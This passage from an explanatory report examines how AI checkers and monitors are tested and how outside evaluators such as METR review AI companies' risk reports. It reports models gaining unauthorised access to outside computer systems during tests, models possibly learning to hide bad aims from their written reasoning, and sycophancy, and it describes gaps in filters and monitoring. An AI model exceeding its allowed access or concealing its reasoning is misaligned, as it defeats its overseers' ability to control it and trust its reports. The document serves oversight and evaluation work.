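| 10% | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

In this example, halving the second checker's error rate helps more than choosing a checker from another model family. The researchers also found little benefit from mixing families when they tested 15 openly available models. With one method, both checkers accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for pairs from the same family.

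These figures come from probes, which are simple programs that read a model's internal activity to predict whether it represents a claim as true. Probes made fewer errors than the models' written answers, but their errors were at least as correlated, so reading a model's internal activity did not provide an independent second opinion.

Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed claims. They note that errors may overlap more when one model judges text another wrote. Using a different model as the reviewer still removes a model's bias toward its own work, but the operator should choose the reviewer for its accuracy on the task. Both models may accept a false claim that is common in their training text.

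### Testing the checker

An operator cannot learn from any of these remedies how many errors her checker misses. To find out, she needs to test it on cases where she already knows the answer. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this for every pairing of a judge with the model it judges, because a judge that works well with one model may score another too high.

Suppose an operator plants 29 errors in copies of an agent's reports and her checker finds all of them. A checker that misses 10% of such errors would find all 29 only about 5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 29), so hers probably misses less than 10%. If her checker finds only eight, its approval means little. She should also include some error-free reports, since a checker that rejects everything would find every planted error.

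The weakness of this test is the choice of errors. A student who forgot the second worker would not think to plant a spreadsheet with a missing worker. An operator who writes her own test cases may likewise leave out the situation she overlooked when she wrote the agent's instructions. Past complaints, faults reported by other users and cases chosen by a colleague are better sources of test errors.

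#### Contradictions as a test without answers

When nobody knows the right answers, an operator can still find errors by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and the operator can tell this without knowing which. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

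The count is only a minimum, because contradictions don't expose every shared error. In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, they also accept the true claim, and the contradiction exposes the error. In the other four, they reject the true claim, which looks the same as a correct answer. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the written answers.

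An operator could ask the checker separately whether an invoice falls within the agreed limit and whether it exceeds it. Two yes answers would show that the checker is unreliable. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that it is reliable, since a checker that applies the limit incorrectly can still be consistent.

#### Measuring a checker on work it produced

Test cases written by people or by another model also don't measure how well a model checks its own work. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, the self-attributing arrangements scored 0.99 on code from another model, but 0.89 or 0.92 on the model's own. A developer who tested only on the other model's code would have deployed a much weaker check than the test indicated. Suppose a checker approves 2% of insecure patches in such a test, but bias makes approval five times as likely in use. If the agent writes 50 insecure patches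 a month, the developer would expect the checker to approve one, but it would approve about five.

The better test uses the model's own work and the same conversation layout as daily use. It also needs a way to establish which pieces of work failed without relying on the checker, such as running the software or comparing payments with the bank statement. The test requires many tasks because only the failures show what the checker misses. If an agent gets 5% of its tasks wrong, the operator has to establish the outcome of about 580 tasks to collect 29 failures. She should repeat the test after any change to the model or instructions.

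Such a test reveals a bias but does not remove it, and it counts only the failures that the other method detects. For example, a patch may pass all of a project's tests and still contain a security hole that no test covers. Rare disasters are harder still to detect this way, because even 580 ordinary tasks may not include one. Khullar and colleagues could do little to study cases in which a model does something seriously harmful of its own accord.

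People also have to decide what counts as a failure, which raises the same problem as with the buyers' and sellers' agents. An operator who wants her agent to do well may sincerely classify a doubtful refund as acceptable, and then credit the checker for approving it. Someone with no stake in the agent should classify at least the doubtful cases, without seeing the checker's verdicts.

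## The record of AI companies that evaluate their own models

An AI company that tests its own model decides what counts as a failure, and it usually also wants to release the model. The best public record of how this works comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Since October 2025 it has published reports on the risks its models pose, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, has reviewed several of the reports. METR had much of the same evidence as Anthropic and disagreed on some points, and both missed problems that surfaced later.

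### The pilot report of 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote this first report as practice, because its safety policy would require something similar once its models became more capable.

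A separate team at Anthropic, whose job is to stress-test such arguments, wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an external one. Both groups accepted the overall level of risk but questioned some of the reasoning. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism and published without waiting for everyone to agree.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in detail. The process took about ten weeks. METR received the full draft, including the passages Anthropic planned to redact. It then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

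One assumption concerned the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which developers read for signs of bad intentions. If developers also penalise those signs in training, the model may learn to leave them out, so their absence proves little. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

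Anthropic's corrected answer is the clearest example of non-public material changing METR's assessment. METR cited it when disputing how much Claude Opus 4's written reasoning could prove. METR thought the model might have learned to keep bad aims out of that reasoning altogether, though it considered this unlikely. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic's first answer was dishonest. Anthropic had the evidence to correct it, but did so only after an outsider asked a follow-up question. Someone who runs an AI agent alone could get a little of the same benefit if a client occasionally asked for the evidence behind one of her assurances.

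METR's other checks were more limited. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to find out whether they would give the same ones, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the company had scaled up training from one model to the next. Redacted details about Claude Opus 4.1 persuaded METR that the report's conclusion covered that model too.

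An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The final version lists 9 and 3, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier issues by then, so anyone who reads only the final documents will underestimate both the faults in the first draft and METR's contribution. In 2026 METR started publishing separate reviews of the original and revised versions of some reports, and it recommends the review of the original.

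In 2025, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a statement that staff had found nothing concerning would carry more weight. It also suggested testing the company's monitors on known incidents or on models trained to misbehave. Anthropic had already run trials in which auditors identified faults that researchers had trained into a model, but METR was not very impressed because those faults were broad and easy to trigger, while a real one might be rare or subtle.

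### METR's reviews in 2026

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal misalignment. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. It would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

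The next review, by METR, was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development (R&D), based partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of questions. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

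In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with it on the report's evidence alone. METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests of the model pointed the same way and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. The review also covers the changes Anthropic planned to make in response.

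Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models that the company was using by 15 July. METR reviewed its misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

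METR again became more worried after seeing non-public material. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had seen only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so reaching this view did not require deep access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

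METR had much greater access for its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the August report, Anthropic had said that AI-driven research might become a problem once progress reached roughly double its earlier pace. It judged that its models had not reached that point, but acknowledged being less confident than before.

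Readers can check little of that disagreement for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. The public must still rely on METR's judgement for much of the case, though METR does not sell the model.

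| METR's review | Subject | METR's view of the conclusion | What METR's agreement relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Limited capabilities and experience with earlier models, as well as the report |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Weeks of public use without major incidents, as well as the report |
| May 2026 | Automated R&D | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of automation |
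| October 2026 | Misalignment | Agreed as a best guess | Mainly limited capabilities |
| November 2026 | Automated R&D | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed | Extensive non-public data |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all five times. One would expect this if the risk was low, but also if METR was too lenient. The absence of a catastrophe can't settle the question, because a one-in-a-hundred risk would usually not cause one.

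METR's reasons are more informative than its verdicts. It relied heavily on the models being too weak to do great harm, an argument that gets weaker with each new model. In 2025 Anthropic could point out that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. By August 2026 Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products. As its models become more capable, Anthropic will have to rely more on its monitoring and alignment tests, the parts of its case that METR has criticised most.

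### Filters that did not run for eleven months

Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In the August report, it disclosed that these filters had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these protections, until April 2026.

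About 50,000 contractors had access to Anthropic's models with the bioweapon filters off and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for.

The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking conversations and turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious ones to a reviewer, so a preventive control and the detective control behind it failed together. A company that counted them as two separate protections would have overestimated its safety.

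The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed the gap, but not who noticed it or how. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the filters were still off, before the gap was discovered. It now acknowledges that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. METR's reviews in March and May were very unlikely to catch the omission because they covered sabotage and automated R&D.

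Because the logging had been off, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the raw transcripts of everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

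The red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention. Anthropic believes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would look much like everyone else's, so a reader might not have recognised them. If 38 of the 378 transcripts had come from people with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them only about 4% of the time, so a problem that large is unlikely. If there had been 19, the chance of seeing none would be about one in five. Reading all 378 would have been a modest job for a company of Anthropic's size.

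Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that there are more likely to be similar problems it does not know about.

Also in April 2026, a tip from outside Anthropic revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to one of Anthropic's most capable models without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the model within 90 minutes of learning about the problem, but its own monitoring had missed the misuse for weeks.

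### An incident that the first search missed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests that might have had internet access. The commentator thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company started this search only after similar events at OpenAI.

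Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and used an AI agent to do the search. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also been connected to the internet. Staff discovered that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and in it they found a fourth incident, which had happened in January of that year.

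METR's request for the records led Anthropic's staff to find the incident. The first search had failed because its list of transcripts was incomplete, and having to supply records to an outsider made the staff compile the list again. The city clerk in Dixon exposed the comptroller's secret account in much the same way, by asking the bank for every statement instead of the usual ones.

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened before Anthropic's February report on that model and METR's March review, but neither could take it into account. METR had drawn some confidence from weeks of public use without major incidents, and an incident during a private test does not contradict that record. But it shows that an absence of known incidents means little when nobody has searched thoroughly. METR had made much the same point in its recommendations the previous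 October.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search found all four incidents again, which is mildly reassuring. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so this one probably catches more than half. This calculation assumes that the search catches or misses each incident independently. It probably also overstates how well the search works, because Anthropic designed the search after studying those four incidents, and unfamiliar kinds of incident might be harder to detect.

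In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident, which it found in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5 without relying on Anthropic's records. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the incidents reflected a failure of operational security as well as problems with the models' alignment. Better model tests would not have fixed the security failure, because the fault was in the setup around the models.

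### When companies report bad news about themselves

Companies sometimes act on their own bad results. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Shelving a nearly finished product is expensive, so a company is unlikely to do it for show. The decision is therefore good evidence that internal tests can find a serious problem and that managers can act on the results despite commercial pressure. But outsiders still don't know how often tests miss a problem or managers fail to act on one, because they cannot tell whether the models that passed should have failed.

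In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still justified "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain. Senior people in the company argued on both sides.

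Anthropic deserves credit for the change, but it made the change after disclosing the incidents, and its regular testing had not prompted it. METR had questioned the sensitivity of the alignment assessment in March, five months earlier, and Anthropic might have raised the rating sooner if it had given that criticism more weight.

The same report includes a more unusual check, in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, its review described the section as candid and largely faithful, but also "more reassuring than the full record supports". It cited repeated failures of a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, and test material that had leaked into training data. It also objected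 that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents, when a less specific account might have been possible.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not rewrite the section. The review was not independent, because a Claude model was judging a report about Claude models, and models can be biased towards their own work. Giving the reviewer access to raw records is still worth copying. A human reviewer would need weeks to read the same records, and the model's criticisms are much more useful than its general approval because they give that reviewer specific places to look.

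#### Who sets the pass mark

The August report also changed two of the thresholds Anthropic uses to evaluate its models. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic believes that its models do not meet the new threshold but may give relevant attackers significant help, so they might have met the old one.

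Companies can have good reasons to change a threshold. Wording such as "significantly help" is vague, and a company learns more about a risk as it studies it. The commentator thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but expects them to do so whenever a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless. He wants a much higher standard for such changes. Under COSO's guidance on generative AI, several parties would have to approve a change to a threshold, which helps only if at least one of them does not benefit from the change.

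### Tests that another company repeats

The benchmark scores a company reports can differ greatly from the results outsiders get, even though these scores should be the easiest of its claims to check because outsiders can run many of the same tests. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems built by the research group Epoch AI. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

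The two results may both be correct. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing power or used a different selection of the problems. But a customer who read the first figure would have expected more than the released model delivered. An outsider checking a laboratory's safety results likewise needs to know which version of the model the company tested and under what conditions.

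Rival companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They published the results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were too willing to help with harmful requests. Except for o3, every model it studied, including its own, showed some tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear.

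OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when these conflicted with a user's request. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to bypass their safety training. In a factual accuracy test without web access, they declined to answer as many as 70% of questions. OpenAI's models answered more questions but also made more mistakes.

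The most believable of these findings go against the interests of the company that published them, such as Anthropic's conclusion that a competitor's models behaved at least as well as its own. A rival's tests are also useful because the company being tested has probably not adjusted its models to pass them. But the two companies' staff share many methods and could overlook the same things.

The exchange had limited influence on releases because both companies tested models that the public was already using. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish an assessment of its models, which could encourage them to be fair or to go easy on each other. A third party could reduce the risk of leniency by choosing which company tests which model, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories.

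### Problems that nobody has counted

Most of this record comes from Anthropic, which chose to publish it. Its disclosures make its failures more visible than those of a company that says nothing, so it can look worse by comparison. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. After reading about the lapses, thezvi viewed Anthropic moderately more favourably, on the assumption that it was not silently leaving out the worst of them, which outsiders cannot confirm.

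Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' public claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra, who works with METR, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the investigators and the companies. METR's November assessment shows how hard it is to publish evidence when the most informative evidence is also the most valuable to competitors.

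Some critics doubt that METR's agreement counts for much. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw, and also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

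METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the charge of leniency, since a reviewer anxious to please would be unlikely to call the August report far from adequate. But a friendly reviewer might criticise a report's arguments freely and still hesitate to reject its conclusion, which matters most to the company. METR has not yet rejected any of Anthropic's overall conclusions, so nobody knows what would happen if it did. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when Anthropic published it.

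A company could estimate how many incidents it has missed by having two teams search the same transcripts separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 incidents, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team has found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all incidents, there are about 30 in total. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

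The estimate is valid only if the teams' searches are independent. If both use the same AI model, their findings will probably overlap too much, making the estimate of what remains too low. Both teams would also miss anything absent from the records they searched, as Anthropic's first search did.

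## Outside review of AI companies in law, contract and proposal

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed. Most outside review of AI companies still depends on such agreements, although a few laws now require some review and several proposals would require more. The value of a review depends on who chooses the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer can see, who can block publication, and what happens after a bad finding. Hiring a reviewer from a separate organisation does not ensure a useful review, as the Gujarat factories showed when they chose and paid their own pollution auditors.

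### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded assessor is a member of an outside organisation who evaluates an AI company from inside, with staff-like access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead it shows the withheld material to outsiders, who publish their conclusions.

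春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news article on the announcement, that the six METR staff use Anthropic's hardware, offices and internal tools, with roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. It withholds the architecture details because evaluators also work with other companies and might leak them by accident, and because, Anthropic says, they rarely matter to a risk assessment. Employees can share these details with explicit approval.

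METR doesn't need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. At the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, the company decides what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish.

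The right to comment on redactions matters because redactions can remove a lot, as they did from METR's November assessment. METR could disclose how much had been redacted, so readers at least knew how much they were taking on trust.

The announced terms give METR no power to delay a release or order a correction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, while METR has only the powers Anthropic grants it. Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check and adds that it has too few staff. This seems too harsh about METR's ability to find problems, since its request for transcripts had already led Anthropic to an incident the company had missed. The criticism is stronger about METR's ability to get problems fixed, because Anthropic alone decides whether to act.

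### Narrower access at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. (Mowshowitz is the commentator who writes as thezvi.)

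Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is checking OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

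Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve each embedded staff member |
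| Who pays | METR takes no payment | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What the reviewer can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk team sees | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Who can block publication | Anthropic can't block a report but can redact set categories | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
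| What follows from a bad finding | METR can publish it | Transluce can publish it, subject to those limits, and a board committee gets the full version |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. OpenAI may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its users, the public would not learn this from Transluce's report.

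The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board partly makes up for this. Transluce will give the committee its unredacted findings and can also bring it disputes over access or redactions. Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the committee can halt a model's release. An unfavorable finding therefore reaches people who can act on it, though they are not obliged to.

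OpenAI's rules also let it ask assessors to delay publication for a disclosure period. A short delay gives the company time to fix a weakness that attackers could exploit. But if the delay lasts until after a release, customers will already be using the model when they read the findings.

#### Talking to employees

An assessor can't learn from documents alone which results the staff distrust. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and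 that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Some rule like this is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or have incomplete information. The requirement to involve OpenAI is harder to defend, since it could discourage employees from speaking if they worry about how their managers would react. Similarly, at Barings, colleagues who had questions about Leeson's trades took them to Leeson himself.

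Apollo and OpenAI have already disagreed about the scope of the work. Apollo had planned to spend four months checking that training did not encourage subversion, that tests did not bring it out, that it had not occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in December that OpenAI had interpreted this as "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

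If Meinke is right, Apollo can't do what it set out to do, because records from one stage of training can't show how models behaved when staff later used them. An outside reviewer and a company can also disagree about what a contract promised. The company has the advantage in such disputes because it controls the records, so the two should agree in advance on a third party to settle them.

#### What has improved since 2025

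OpenAI's earlier terms gave evaluators less freedom. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviewed and approved evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The company offered to pay all evaluators regardless of their results, and some declined. One of the contract excerpts it published made the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by that contract would have needed permission to explain what the evaluator had not been allowed to see.

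By contrast, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe its conditions and limits as essential to the deal. Transluce will list what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Without this information, readers can't tell a thorough search that found nothing from a cursory one.

METR has also tried separating reviews from product launches. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote the public report but could disclose non-public information only with the companies' approval. It intends to repeat the exercise periodically, so reviewers need not finish by a release date.

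### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require them to hire any outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a release.

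Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. This puts a record of the incident outside the company, but only once the company has noticed it. Anthropic found one of its security incidents about seven months late, and a reporting deadline would not have helped during that time.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. These updates could help prevent managers from ignoring a complaint. A salesperson who found a suppressed test result would probably have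 to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois goes further than either. SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to do so. Because the audits are required by law, a developer can't cancel them after a bad year. But if developers can choose their auditor and replace a strict one, the audits could have the same weakness as the pollution audits in Gujarat.

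### Self-assessment and outside evaluation in the EU

The EU's AI Act allows self-review in many cases where an AI system can seriously affect people's lives. The company that develops a high-risk system for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams checks for itself whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body, and AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for those products.

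The Act compensates for self-assessment mostly with detective controls. The developer must sign a declaration that the system complies, keep the technical documentation for ten years and usually register the system in an EU database. Authorities can then inspect the documents, but a hiring system, for example, may have rejected thousands of applicants by then. These rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

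For the most capable general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 comes closer to outside review. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to doing their own testing. They can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find qualified evaluators after a public search of at least 20 business days. The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but a company that offers poor terms may get few applicants.

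The company chooses its evaluators under the code, but the Commission has stronger powers under the Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only arrangement here in which a public authority can choose the reviewer, demand access and act on the result.

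### Which rules reach small operators

The state laws described here hardly affect someone who uses an AI agent built by another company. They apply to developers of the largest models, and their main duties apply only to large companies. The EU code is also for developers.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to small deployers. A ten-person recruitment agency that uses AI to rank applicants will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs the agency controls for at least six months. It won't need an outside auditor, and the same person could apparently both run and oversee the system.

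The Act comes much closer to segregation of duties for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

A shopkeeper whose AI agent pays suppliers is unlikely to fall under any of these rules. She may still have duties under tax, data protection or contract law, but no AI law described here would require her to have someone else review the agent's payments.

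### Auditors who work for the board

An AI company could also have its own employees check its safety work on behalf of the board. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent team, independent of senior management, that assesses the company's risk management and reports directly to the board. The team could tell the board whether safety controls work in practice and receive complaints from whistleblowers.

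The company pays the auditors, so their independence depends on the board, which should decide whom to hire, what to pay them and whether to dismiss the head of the team. The auditors can see more than most outsiders, including plans and trade secrets, without the risk of a leak to a competitor. They report bad findings to directors, who can delay a release, but they usually don't publish anything, so the public may never hear about those findings.

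*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines practical choices, such as whether to audit only the models or also the company's decision-making, how often to audit, and whether to use employees, outsiders or both. Using both could work well for AI because employees know where the records are, and outside specialists can test a model without later having to work for the people who built it.

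Schuett acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits of internal audit. It costs money, slows work down, and depends on auditors who are able and willing to find faults. Schuett proposes it as an extra layer of protection that can't replace the others.

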